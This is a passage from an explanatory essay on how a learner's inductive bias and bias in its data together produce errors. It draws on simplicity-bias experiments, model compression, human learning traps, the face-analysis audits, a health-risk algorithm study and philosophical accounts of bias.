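| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The second column is the best evidence against a preference for texture. Each piece of the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so the texture of fur or elephant skin should still be visible in it. If ResNet-50 relied mainly on texture, shuffling the pieces should have made little difference, but the network with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of this loss may come from the artificial edges between the pieces.

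The third column is weaker evidence. By the paper's own measurements, a filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. These measurements don't share a common scale, but smoothing may have done less damage partly because it was milder, so the network may depend on texture more than the third column suggests.

The two papers also use "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call much of the same information local shape. The hybrids may therefore have revealed a real preference for small-scale patterns, for which "texture" may be a misleading name.

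Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that the same ResNet-50 design kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle, from 27.6 to 61.8 per cent. We can't credit the whole gain to the data, because the modern recipe uses a longer schedule and stronger safeguards against overfitting as well as altered copies of the pictures. Some of the altered pictures may also resemble the shuffled ones, which would make the test easier. Modern training also doesn't help every design equally. MobileNetV3, a small network, kept only 21.7 per cent, so architecture or size may still matter.

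Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on images from other domains. The networks depended most on colour in medical images and on texture in aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing estates look like repeated patterns. A preference for texture would be appropriate there, even if it leads a network to misclassify cats.

### When the simpler cue is less reliable

A neural network can rely on a simple cue even when correctly labelled examples show that another cue is better. Suppose a network has to distinguish swans from bears. Colour separates them except for polar bears, while shape separates them all but requires a more complicated rule. A network biased toward simple rules may go by colour and misclassify new polar bears, even though every polar bear in its training set was labelled correctly.

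Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with artificial data, which let them define simplicity exactly. Each example was a list of numbers, each a cue to the label. For the simple cue, positive examples lay above zero and negative ones below, so one dividing point was enough to separate them. For a complex cue, positive and negative examples alternated in five or seven bands along the scale, so separating them took four or six dividing points.

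In the first experiments, every cue was perfectly reliable. To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of one set of cues among the test cases and left the rest unchanged. Shuffling all the complex cues had no effect on the network's classifications, but shuffling the simple cue reduced its accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex cues and one simple cue.

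The same thing happened with pictures that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a 0 always above a car and a 1 always above a truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it could not use the digit. Shah and colleagues also proved that standard training of a network with one hidden layer, on a simplified version of the artificial data, puts nearly all the useful weight on the simple cue.

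In the earlier experiments, the evidence was consistent with using any of the cues, so the results showed only a preference. In a further experiment, the simple cue was less reliable than the others. For one example in ten, its value fell in a range that gave no information about the label. A learner using only that cue had to guess in those cases, so its accuracy could not exceed 95 per cent. Each complex cue still predicted the label perfectly.

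The networks used the simple cue anyway, and classified between 94 and 95 per cent of new cases correctly. When Shah and colleagues removed that cue, which was accurate but less informative, and trained the same kinds of network on the same number of examples, accuracy on new cases rose to 100 per cent. The networks could therefore express a correct rule, and the sample was large enough for them to learn it.

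This fits the definition of an error caused by a preferential bias. The labels were right, and the test cases came from the same source as the training examples. About 5 per cent of the training examples contradicted the simple rule, while none contradicted the complex ones.

The networks still got between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples right, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions too, but in a way that didn't carry over to new cases. An investigator who saw only these figures would probably diagnose overfitting and collect more data, but the sample was already large enough to learn from the complex cues, and removing an input would have worked better.

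Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings and none removed the preference, but they point out that this doesn't rule out a remedy. Combining several networks also failed, as did adversarial training, which trains a network on examples slightly altered to fool it.

It is hard to say how often this happens outside the laboratory. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a "feature". They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than the ones in common use. The preference is also not a fixed property of all neural networks, since a change of activation functions can weaken it, as in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*

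### Compressing a network

Engineers often compress a trained network to run on a phone or another small device. One method, pruning, sets many of the network's weights to zero. If the data stay the same, any change in the errors must come from the change in the learner.

Sara Hooker and colleagues used this comparison in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020). They trained many networks with and without compression, and looked for pictures that the compressed and uncompressed networks usually classified differently. One task was to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Compression barely affected overall accuracy, but it raised the error rate disproportionately for groups that were rare in the data, such as blond men.

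An overall score can hide such a change. Suppose 1 per cent of the photographs show blond men, and compression raises the error rate for them from 20 to 60 per cent. If nothing else changes, the overall error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points.

Compression caused the additional errors, but it probably would have harmed blond men less if the training set had contained more of them. A network with fewer weights has to drop some patterns, and dropping those that affect few training examples adds least to its training error. The hospital's model favoured its more numerous patients for a similar reason. Here too, the limits of the learner and the make-up of the sample produce the errors together. Hooker later made this point in a public debate about whether biased systems are only a data problem.

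### Learning traps

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the examples. Outside the laboratory, a learner's own decisions often determine what it sees next. Psychologists call it a learning trap when a person forms a false rule from early experience and then avoids the cases that would correct it. This can happen even if everything she sees is true.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found that people reliably fell into such a trap and that several measures designed to prevent it failed. They had introduced the task in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), where they asked 101 people to play beekeepers and decide which hives to harvest. The cartoon bees differed in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body. Only two features mattered, and a bee was dangerous only if it had the wrong value on both. Harvesting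 from friendly bees earned two cents, a sting cost ten cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

One group learned after every decision whether the bees had been friendly, while the other learned this only if they had tried to harvest. In a final test without feedback, the first group made the right choice 81.5 per cent of the time and the second 71.5 per cent. On average, 83 per cent of the second group's choices agreed with the one-feature rule that fitted them best, compared with 74 per cent in the first group. A player who followed the true rule perfectly would agree with such a rule 75 per cent of the time.

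Suppose bees are dangerous only if they have both two legs and spots. A player harvests from six-legged striped bees and six-legged spotted bees, both friendly, and then two-legged spotted bees sting her. Both the true rule and the simpler rule "avoid bees with two legs" fit all three experiences. If she adopts the simpler rule, she also avoids two-legged striped bees, which are friendly. Like the staircase learner after three labels, she is missing the fourth, but here her own decisions keep her from getting it. She is never stung again, so her rule seems to work.

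Rich and Gureckis simulated this with a learner that gradually pays more attention to features that have been useful. It fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the hives it chose to harvest. Another simulated learner avoided the trap when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives, so the problem was which cases were missing, not how many.

They also ran the simulation without the shifts of attention. With feedback only on its choices, this learner came close to the best possible score, although it was slower to learn which bees to avoid. With full feedback, it did worse than the learner that shifted its attention. Whether the same inductive bias was appropriate therefore depended on the feedback.

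Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, repeated the experiment with 456 people and also varied the order of the first 24 bees. One order was misleading, because a single feature separated friendly from dangerous bees until the remaining friendly kind appeared. Another, meant to help, showed every friendly kind before any dangerous one. In the standard condition, the order was random. After 96 learning trials, each person classified 16 bees without feedback. The table shows the percentage of people whose choices fitted each rule on at least 15 of the 16 bees, and the remaining people fitted neither rule.

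| Feedback | Early order | True rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every choice | Random | 72.0 | 5.3 |
| After every choice | Misleading | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| After every choice | Helpful | 83.8 | 3.7 |
| Only after approaching | Random | 48.0 | 21.3 |
| Only after approaching | Misleading | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| Only after approaching | Helpful | 54.0 | 28.9 |

The misleading order had little effect on people who got full feedback. Among those who got feedback only on the bees they approached, it doubled the number who used only one feature. Misleading early examples and selective feedback therefore did much more harm together than either did alone.

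The helpful order didn't reduce the trap in this experiment, but it did in a repeat with more abstract pictures. A further attempt with more frequent dangerous bees didn't increase use of the true rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that narrowing people's attention may be easier than widening it.

Other groups have found the same basic effect. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in a public replication record, lists a successful repeat of the first 2018 experiment, with an effect of similar size. Of the three follow-ups of all kinds that it lists, two succeeded and one had mixed results.

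In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) let trapped learners watch a partner who used the best rule. Some escaped, but most did not. Children may be less prone to the trap than adults. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task of this type and learned its true structure better.

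In the 2025 experiment, people could avoid a bee without classifying it as dangerous. Approaching a friendly bee earned one point and approaching a dangerous one lost three, so approaching gained points on average only if the bee had more than a 75 per cent chance of being friendly. In the final test, someone who thought an untested kind was probably friendly, but put the chance below 75 per cent, was therefore right to avoid it.

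People's stated beliefs are weaker evidence that they learned a false rule than their choices are. In the 2015 experiment, people with selective feedback estimated on average that 35.8 per cent of hives were dangerous, while those with full feedback estimated 28.2 per cent. The true figure was 25 per cent, and anyone who fully believed a one-feature rule should have said 50. The difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

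Caution is a poor reason for avoiding a kind of bee throughout the learning phase, though. A player who expects to meet it ten more times can try it once and stop if she gets stung. On average, the trial is worthwhile if the chance that the bee is friendly is more than 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. Large losses do seem to discourage such trials. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, replicated the trap, and Liu and colleagues report that far fewer people fell into it when the payoffs were reversed, with small losses for three kinds of bee and a large gain for the fourth.

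In the trap, an inductive bias produces a data bias. The trapped player's record of harvests contains no false labels, but it is missing friendly two-legged bees. Someone who later trained a program on that record could reasonably blame the sample for the program's errors, although the gap in the sample arose because the first learner preferred a simple rule.

### Learning from another learner's answers

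A learner's bias can also put wrong labels into someone else's data. In iterated learning, one person learns from examples and then answers questions, and her answers become the examples for the next person. People learn much of what they know about language and custom in roughly this way.

Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky published an experiment with chains of learners in 2007. The first person in each chain saw pairs of values and learned to predict one quantity from the other. That person's predictions became the training examples for the second person, and so on. Some chains started with a rising straight line and others with a falling line, a curve or random pairs. Most chains drifted towards a rising straight line, whatever they started with.

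Nobody in the middle of a chain saw the original function. Each person might learn faithfully from her predecessor's answers, but those answers already contained the predecessor's mistakes. Because people tend to err toward a rising line, the mistakes accumulated instead of cancelling out.

Bayes' rule gives an idealized account of this drift. Suppose all the learners share the same prior P(*h*). Each one sees data *d*, adopts a hypothesis *h* at random with its posterior probability P(*h* | *d*), and produces new data according to that hypothesis. If one learner holds each hypothesis with a probability equal to its prior, her data have the overall probability P(*d*), and the next learner adopts *h* with probability

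Σ P(*d*) P(*h* | *d*) = P(*h*),

where the sum runs over all possible data. Once the learners' beliefs are distributed like the prior, they stay that way. If any hypothesis can produce data that lead to any other, the chain approaches this distribution from every starting point.

For example, a chain of gardeners might all start out 80 per cent confident that a certain plant grows better with more water, when in fact it usually grows worse. Each gardener learns from one example, and an example agrees with the rule behind it nine times out of ten. The first gardener sees a real plant and has a 37 per cent chance of adopting the wrong rule. She then makes up an example from the rule she has adopted and passes it to the next gardener, who does the same. The third gardener has a 68 per cent chance of being wrong, and the tenth has a chance of almost 80 per cent, because by then the real plant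 has practically no influence on what the gardeners believe.

This result depends on how learners choose. If each gardener adopted the more probable rule, one contrary example would overcome the 80 per cent prior. Every gardener would then follow the example she was given, and a long chain would be equally likely to end with either rule. If the prior were 95 per cent, no single example could overcome it, and every gardener would adopt the wrong rule. We therefore can't infer the strength of a shared bias directly from the end of a chain unless we also know how people choose between hypotheses.

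### Comparing people with networks

The people and networks in these experiments often failed to use rules they could learn. Networks learned the complex cues when the simple one was absent, and most people learned the true rule about bees when they got full feedback. A preference for simpler rules can explain both errors, so we need not suppose that the learners were unable to express the right rule.

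Most people gave up the one-feature rule once they saw evidence against it, but the networks in the decisive test by Shah and colleagues kept to the simple cue even though their training set contained the contrary evidence. This doesn't show that people are generally better at abandoning simple rules, because the tasks were very different. The bee task had only two relevant features, and people were told from the start that combinations of features would predict danger perfectly. The simulated learner also mastered the task when given full feedback.

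Comparisons on the same pictures have a different problem. A person and a network that classify the same hybrid of cat and elephant have had different training. The person has spent years watching and handling objects, while the network has seen only labelled photographs. The gap between 95.9 and 22.1 per cent therefore reflects differences in both the learners and their earlier data, and researchers cannot separate the two by giving an adult only the network's training.

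Similar scores are equally hard to interpret. After the 6 × 6 shuffle, CLIP kept 75.8 per cent of its accuracy and people kept 76.3 per cent, but they might have used different cues. People also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time.

The same uncertainty about earlier experience affects experiments that involve only people. Participants may favour rising lines because of how the human mind works, or because they have met many quantities in everyday life that increase together. In the second case, they learned the preference from data before the experiment, although it counts as an inductive bias within the experiment.

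## Errors in deployed systems

Experimenters know which examples they gave a learner, even if they don't know what it learned before. People who investigate a deployed system often know neither. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. The companies described their methods only vaguely and didn't mention their training data, so outsiders couldn't run the most informative tests, which change either the data or the learner and keep the other the same.

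An investigator may also lack the correct answers needed to check a system's predictions. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) discusses universities that predict which students will succeed. A university has no grades for the applicants it rejected, so an investigator can't count how many rejections were mistakes. Some of its records may also contain opinions instead of facts. If tutors' informal assessments count towards "success", the model learns to predict what tutors think, and tutors may give different ratings to students who perform equally well.

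### The view that bias is a data problem

Many people in machine learning attribute such errors to the data. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos went further in an opinion article, describing decisions as passing from biased humans to algorithms that are "mathematically incapable of bias". He compared the algorithms to the formula *y* = *ax* + *b*, which can't be racist or sexist.

The view is most convincing for general learning algorithms, which have no societal bias before they are given data. If someone swapped two groups throughout the training data, such an algorithm would produce the same model with the groups swapped, and the errors would move from one group to the other. Which group suffers must therefore depend on the data. Fazelpour and Danks likewise say that basically all learning algorithms produce models that partly mirror the statistics of their data, which is often summed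 up as "bias in, bias out".

But the argument explains only which group suffers, not how much. Suppose a blood test gives readings spread evenly from 0 to 100. A reading above 50 indicates a disease in group P, but in group Q only a reading above 70 does. A learner that can use only one cut-off for everybody is trained on plenty of correctly labelled records, 90 per cent of them from P. It makes the fewest mistakes with a cut-off of 50, which misdiagnoses nobody in P and 20 per cent of Q. If 90 per cent of the records came from Q, the best cut-off would be 70, which misdiagnoses 20 per cent of P and nobody in Q.

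Equal numbers from each group wouldn't solve the problem. Any cut-off between 50 and 70 would then misdiagnose 10 per cent of people overall, and moving it within that range would only change how the errors are split between the groups. A learner that could use a separate cut-off for each group would make no errors with any of these samples. The errors occur only because the learner is limited to one cut-off, and the data determine which people are misdiagnosed as a result.

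The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, agrees with Domingos that bias is relative to a particular model and setting, and that attempts to remove it can make things worse. But he argues that if *x* is biased, *ax* + *b* will be biased too, and that people chose the inputs and structure of the systems now in use. Domingos's subtitle says that "debiasing" an algorithm means adding bias. If so, a system's bias can come from its designer's decisions as well as from its data.

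### Hooker's reply

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that a model can amplify the bias in its data, and that engineers usually can't correct the data well enough to prevent this. To resample or reweight the data, engineers must know in advance which sensitive features are responsible for the harm. They also need complete labels for those features and for every proxy, meaning any other variable from which a learner could infer them. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for race.

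Real data sets rarely meet both conditions. Large collections of images, text or video contain too many features to label them all. Data sets also define racial categories inconsistently, and people often find questions about race or gender intrusive, so the answers are noisy or incomplete. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* adds that data about people tend to reflect existing inequalities, so a perfectly balanced data set is often impossible to obtain.

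Hooker claims only that complete correction of the data is infeasible "more often than not". That is enough for her argument, because the design of the learner affects how much harm any remaining imbalance does. Her evidence includes the compression experiments and work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on differential privacy, a technique that keeps a model from revealing too much about any one person in its training data. It limits how far a single example can change the model and adds random noise. In their experiments, the technique reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets written in African-American English.

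Neural networks tend to learn unusual and difficult examples late, so stopping training early lowers accuracy more on those than on common ones. As with compression, the overall accuracy may hardly reflect this loss.

In all these cases the design made errors worse for groups that were already rare or difficult in the data. These cases are good evidence against the claim that a model merely reflects its data, but they don't show that the same designs would do as much harm with better data. Hooker accepts this. She describes the overall harm as a product of data and design together, attributes several well-known failures to the over- and under-representation of groups, and says she isn't asking anyone to ignore the data. A defender of the data view can accept that design affects accuracy and still maintain that the imbalance came first.

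The remaining dispute is mostly about where to spend effort. Hooker thinks that changing the design is often more feasible than collecting comprehensive labels. She may be right, but a remedy being easier isn't evidence about the cause. Changing the design also doesn't remove the need for labels. The learner with two cut-offs has to know which group each patient belongs to, and anyone checking whether a new design has helped a group has to identify its members in the test data.

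Hooker suggests partly getting around this by having people inspect the examples that a compressed model and the original classify differently. This doesn't require labels for sensitive features, but it may miss errors that both models make.

Inductive bias and bias in data are no easier to separate in language models. *Bias in the Machine?* cites work by Degelin and colleagues as showing that unbalanced training data isn't the only source of bias, because fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose, reproduces and intensifies it. But fine-tuning usually involves new examples as well as changes to the model, so we can't tell from this finding alone which of them is responsible.

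### Two audits of face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that overall accuracy hid large differences between groups. The two existing test collections they examined were unsuitable for testing this, because 79.6 per cent of the people in one and 86.2 per cent in the other had lighter skin. They built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which they grouped into "lighter" and "darker". They submitted the photographs to services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the percentage of people each service misclassified.

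| Service | Everyone | Lighter men | Darker men | Lighter women | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 34.5 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 34.7 |

Poor photographs could have caused some of this, because the European pictures tended to be sharper and the poses more uniform. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 photographs were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker people. They found the same pattern there, with Microsoft's classifier misclassifying 23.8 per cent of the darker women and none of the other people.

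This makes image quality an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but it doesn't settle whether the data or the learner was at fault. The companies hadn't disclosed what they trained on, though many people have since cited the audit as an example of unrepresentative training data. That explanation is plausible because few darker-skinned women appeared in the public collections, but those were test collections. Buolamwini and Gebru also caution that skin colour may not be the whole cause, since darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data.

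Design may have contributed to the Face++ errors. The service misclassified 34.5 per cent of darker women but only 0.7 per cent of darker men, so nearly all its mistakes on darker faces were women classified as men. Services like these typically calculate a score and answer "male" or "female" depending on whether the score is above or below a threshold. A different threshold might have corrected some of those mistakes without new data, though it would probably have misclassified more men. Buolamwini and Gebru object that the companies chose the thresholds and gave users no way to adjust them.

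All three companies released new versions within months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested these in August 2018 on the same photographs. The error rate for darker women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent at Face++ and from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent at IBM. Amazon's and Kairos's services, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker women.

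The improvement shows that most of the original errors were avoidable. If a service can classify 98.5 per cent of the darker women correctly, their photographs must contain enough information to classify them, unless the company tuned its system to these pictures. The Bayes risk was therefore probably low, and the earlier errors came from the training data, the learner or both.

We can't tell from the re-audit how much of the improvement came from better data, because it measured the combined effect of whatever each company had done. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it had expanded its training data and also improved its classifier. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that IBM responded partly by building a new data set with images from Bollywood films, and that models like these do better on darker faces when they get better data.

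A company could test whether an improvement in its system came mainly from new data or a new design by training four versions, one for each combination of old or new data with the old or new design. If the new data helped the old design about as much as it helped the new one, and the new design achieved little with the old data, the results would strongly support the view that the improvement came mainly from the data. If neither change helped much without the other, attributing most of the improvement to either one would make little sense. Outsiders can't run this comparison because they have access only to the finished services.

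The re-audit also doesn't show how well the new versions work on other kinds of photographs. The companies knew about the first audit and had a reason to improve their systems' accuracy on official portraits. These are relatively easy to classify because people face the camera in good light, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on pictures taken in less controlled conditions.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

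In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a study of a health-risk algorithm. Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care to people with complex needs. According to *Machine learning in medicine*, it was applied to millions of Americans every year.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race as an input. Its users treated a high score as a sign of poor health. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital with the patients' later costs and medical records.

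Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same healthcare costs, as the algorithm predicted, but the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This gap arose because spending on Black patients averaged about $1,800 a year less than spending on equally ill white patients. Poorer access to care was one likely cause of the lower spending.

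Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The bills were accurate, and the error could have occurred even with a representative and complete set of them. A learner that had memorized every patient's true cost would still have ranked a patient who cost $5,000 above an equally ill one who cost $3,200. The mistake was to use correct evidence for the concept "expensive patient" as evidence for the concept "ill patient".

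In the earlier experiments, learners made errors on correct evidence, and a better learner could have classified the same cases correctly. Here, a learner that predicted cost better would only have reproduced the difference in spending more accurately. A learner with a poor inductive bias might have selected more of the sickest patients by accident, but it would have been failing at the task its designers gave it.

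Obermeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by training new models on the same patients and input variables, changing only what the models had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 per cent.

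This is better evidence about a cause than the face audits, because only one thing changed, but either side of the dispute could cite the result as support. Spending on Black patients was lower because of inequalities in the world, and the records reflected them, which is consistent with "bias in, bias out". But the remedy was a design decision, and it worked without adding patients or correcting bills.

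The fault counts as a data bias if the labels are judged as a measure of illness, because cost measured it poorly. That description is accurate, but it could lead an engineer to look for wrong entries in the records. Fazelpour and Danks avoid this by treating the specification of the problem as a separate source of bias, which arises before anyone collects data or chooses a learner. For example, a university has to decide whether "success" means grades, later salary or something else, and each choice can favour different students.

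The effect of a target depends on how people use the predictions. Suppose minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. A model that predicts first-year grades could harm them if the university uses it to decide whom to admit, but help them if the university uses it to decide whom to support. Similarly, predicted cost would have been a sensible target for an insurer planning next year's budget.

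## Whether an inappropriate inductive bias is a bias in the critical sense

Someone who calls the health-risk algorithm "biased" is criticizing it. Mitchell used the word for something every learner needs to generalize. An inappropriate inductive bias is hard to assign to either use, because it causes errors even though the learner may have reasoned as well as it could from true evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether the word has one meaning or two, and about what has to go wrong before a bias deserves criticism.

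### Bias as a way of settling open questions

On the functional account, a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, argues that a bias in this sense is neither good nor bad in itself. One of her examples is a bent coin that lands on one face more often than the other. A magician can use it to please an audience, but it becomes objectionable when someone bets with it against people who think it is fair.

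Antony argues that people could know very little without such biases. Each of us observes a small part of the world, and what we observe always fits many theories. Children nevertheless master a language by the age of four. She concludes that people bring assumptions to the evidence, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives an example from vision. A printed image shows two shaded circles, and most people see the left one as a bump and the right one as a dent. The light reaching the eye also fits the reverse arrangement, as well as two flat circles, which is what the page contains. The visual system settles on a bump and a dent because it assumes that light comes from above, which would make a bump bright at the top and a dent dark at the top.

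The eye receives the pattern of light correctly, so this illusion is a misclassification on accurate evidence. The assumption behind it usually works well because sunlight comes from above. Johnson points out that deep-sea creatures, whose light might come from cracks below, would do better with the opposite assumption. They would see a dent where we see a bump.

The same bias can take different forms. Johnson imagines three evaluators who each reject a woman, Mary, for a graduate programme in mathematics. The first has written books claiming that women are worse at abstract thinking. The second sincerely believes in equality but finds, for reasons she can't state, that Mary seems less suitable. The third is a program trained on the records of past students, most of them men. All three get from "woman" to "unsuitable", but only the first has a belief that we could discover by asking, so a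 learner can have a bias without knowing it.

Johnson thinks Mitchell's inductive bias is perhaps the closest historical counterpart to this idea. On the functional account, then, an inappropriate inductive bias is a bias of the same sort as an appropriate one. The account doesn't by itself explain what makes some biases bad. Antony's explanation is that bad biases are ordinary biases operating in the wrong contexts, and that "the problem lies with the environment, not the biases."

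Antony has a reason for wanting a neutral notion of bias. Some feminist critics of science rejected impartiality as an impossible ideal, but also objected to the partiality of male scientists. Antony calls this the "Bias Paradox", because someone who thinks everyone is partial needs another ground for complaint. Blaming the context in which a bias operates provides one, and it resembles Utgoff and Mitchell's idea that a bias is appropriate or inappropriate to a task. But sometimes people choose the context. The person who bets with the bent coin chose to use it there, and an engineer may have chosen to use a learner on a problem that doesn't suit it.

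### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly proposes that a bias in the critical sense is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, so random mistakes don't count, however many there are. The norm may concern evidence, morality or practical success. An evaluator who ignores Mary's excellent grades breaks a norm about evidence, and one who turns her down because he doesn't respect women breaks a moral norm.

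This account can explain why people rarely notice their own biases. They judge everyone's conduct by the norms they already accept, and they usually find that their own conforms but find more to criticize in other people's. Similarly, if a learner tests its conclusions only by its own standards, a false rule can pass every test.

The staircase learner is a good test of Kelly's account, because we know exactly which examples it was given and which hypotheses it could express. After three correct labels (on at 01, off at 11 and 00), only one conjunction remained, and it wrongly classified 10 as off. Whether this makes the learner biased in Kelly's sense depends on which norm we apply.

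### A learner with no sign of its error

The learner departs from the truth systematically, because it will give the same wrong answer every time the switches are at 10. Kelly counts truth among the norms that a bias can break. By that norm, systematic error is enough for bias, whether or not the learner reasoned badly.

But this seems too harsh a judgement of reasoning. Suppose a nurse's thermometer reads half a degree low, but nobody has told her and none of the readings looks odd. All day, she believes her patients' temperatures are lower than they are. We would call the thermometer biased, but hardly the nurse. One explanation is that truth is the aim of belief, while the norm for a believer is to pursue it responsibly by following the evidence.

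The staircase learner's evidence was true, unlike hers, and its error came from an assumption it supplied itself. The learner therefore contributed more to its error than she did to hers. That doesn't yet show a fault in the learner, because any learner that generalizes has to supply some assumption.

The learner obeys a norm of fitting the evidence if that norm only forbids contradicting the evidence. If the norm forbids any conclusion that the evidence doesn't establish, the learner breaks it, since the three labels fit "on at 10" just as well as "off at 10". But a learner that guessed "on" would also break this stricter norm, as would anyone who generalizes from examples, so it can't be what people have in mind when they accuse someone of bias.

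A norm between these extremes allows a learner to go beyond the evidence but requires it to keep some doubt. The staircase learner has no doubt, because it has only one hypothesis left, and this is a more serious complaint. A person who had been wrong before about how things work would have reason to suspect that her list of possible rules was incomplete, but a simple program has no record of past failures to give it such a reason.

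We also can't excuse the learner just because it needed some bias. Mitchell's argument shows only that a learner needs some inductive bias, so it can't justify a restriction to conjunctions in particular. A learner without bias would have left 10 undecided, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* notes that a false prediction is hardly better than no prediction, and may be worse.

The learner doesn't have a duty to revise its rule yet either, because nothing it has seen conflicts with the rule. The strongest criticism we can make at this stage is of the choice to consider only conjunctions. An electrician who made that choice would be at fault because she knows how staircase lights work, but someone who had only ever lived in single-storey houses probably wouldn't be.

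We can therefore reasonably call this learner's answers biased, as we would the thermometer's readings, without calling its reasoning biased. Kelly's account allows this distinction, because he holds that an unbiased process can produce a biased result.

### A learner whose hypotheses have all failed

The fourth label, "on" at 10, leaves the learner with no conjunction that fits, so either its language or a label is at fault.

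A person in this position could reasonably suspect first that a label is wrong. She should recheck the labels for 01 and 10, because dropping either one would leave a conjunction that fits the rest, while dropping 11 or 00 would not. If whoever reads the switches makes a mistake one time in ten, and the light is really off at 10, three separate readings would all be wrongly recorded as "on" only one time in a thousand. If both labels survive such checks, she has good evidence that the problem is her language.

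If she still insists that the light is off at 10, she contradicts her evidence and refuses to revise. She now breaks norms that she didn't break before, and "biased" in the critical sense describes her reasoning as well as her answers. Her restriction to conjunctions hasn't changed since she had three labels, so she is blameworthy for how she responds to evidence against it.

A program with a fixed language can't add a new concept, so it makes little sense to say that it has a duty to add one. The duty falls on people who could change the program or stop using it. If the designer can see that the program misclassifies one of its four training examples and uses it anyway, the designer is at fault. The designer could also have let the program report that no rule fits, instead of requiring an answer.

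The shaded circles show that a person who can't revise a bias may still be able to revise her beliefs. Suppose a viewer runs her finger over the page and finds it flat. She will still see a bump, because the assumption about light is probably built into her visual system, where, according to Johnson, reasoning and introspection don't reach it. She isn't at fault for seeing the bump, but she would be if she went on believing it was there.

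This second stage is awkward for the functional account. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) answers Johnson by arguing that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. The learner with four labels seems to be such a case. Its evidence now settles what happens at 10, yet it may still answer "off". Similarly, the evaluator has Mary's excellent grades in front of him and ignores them.

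A defender of the functional account could reply that something can keep its function even when it operates in the wrong circumstances. The immune system still has the function of fighting infection when it attacks pollen. Likewise, the restriction to conjunctions still has the function of narrowing down the hypotheses, even if it goes on excluding them when none is left. This reply is fair, but it explains only why the restriction is still a bias. We need a norm to explain what is wrong with keeping it. Johnson treats the two accounts as complementary, with the functional one covering good and bad biases and Kelly's helping to tell them apart.

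### Good biases and symmetry

Kelly's account has trouble with biases that nobody wants to criticize. Vision scientists call the assumption that light comes from overhead a bias, though it usually helps people see correctly. Kelly responds by distinguishing a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one. In the non-pejorative sense, a bias departs from some standard of symmetry, such as a fair coin's equal chances of heads and tails.

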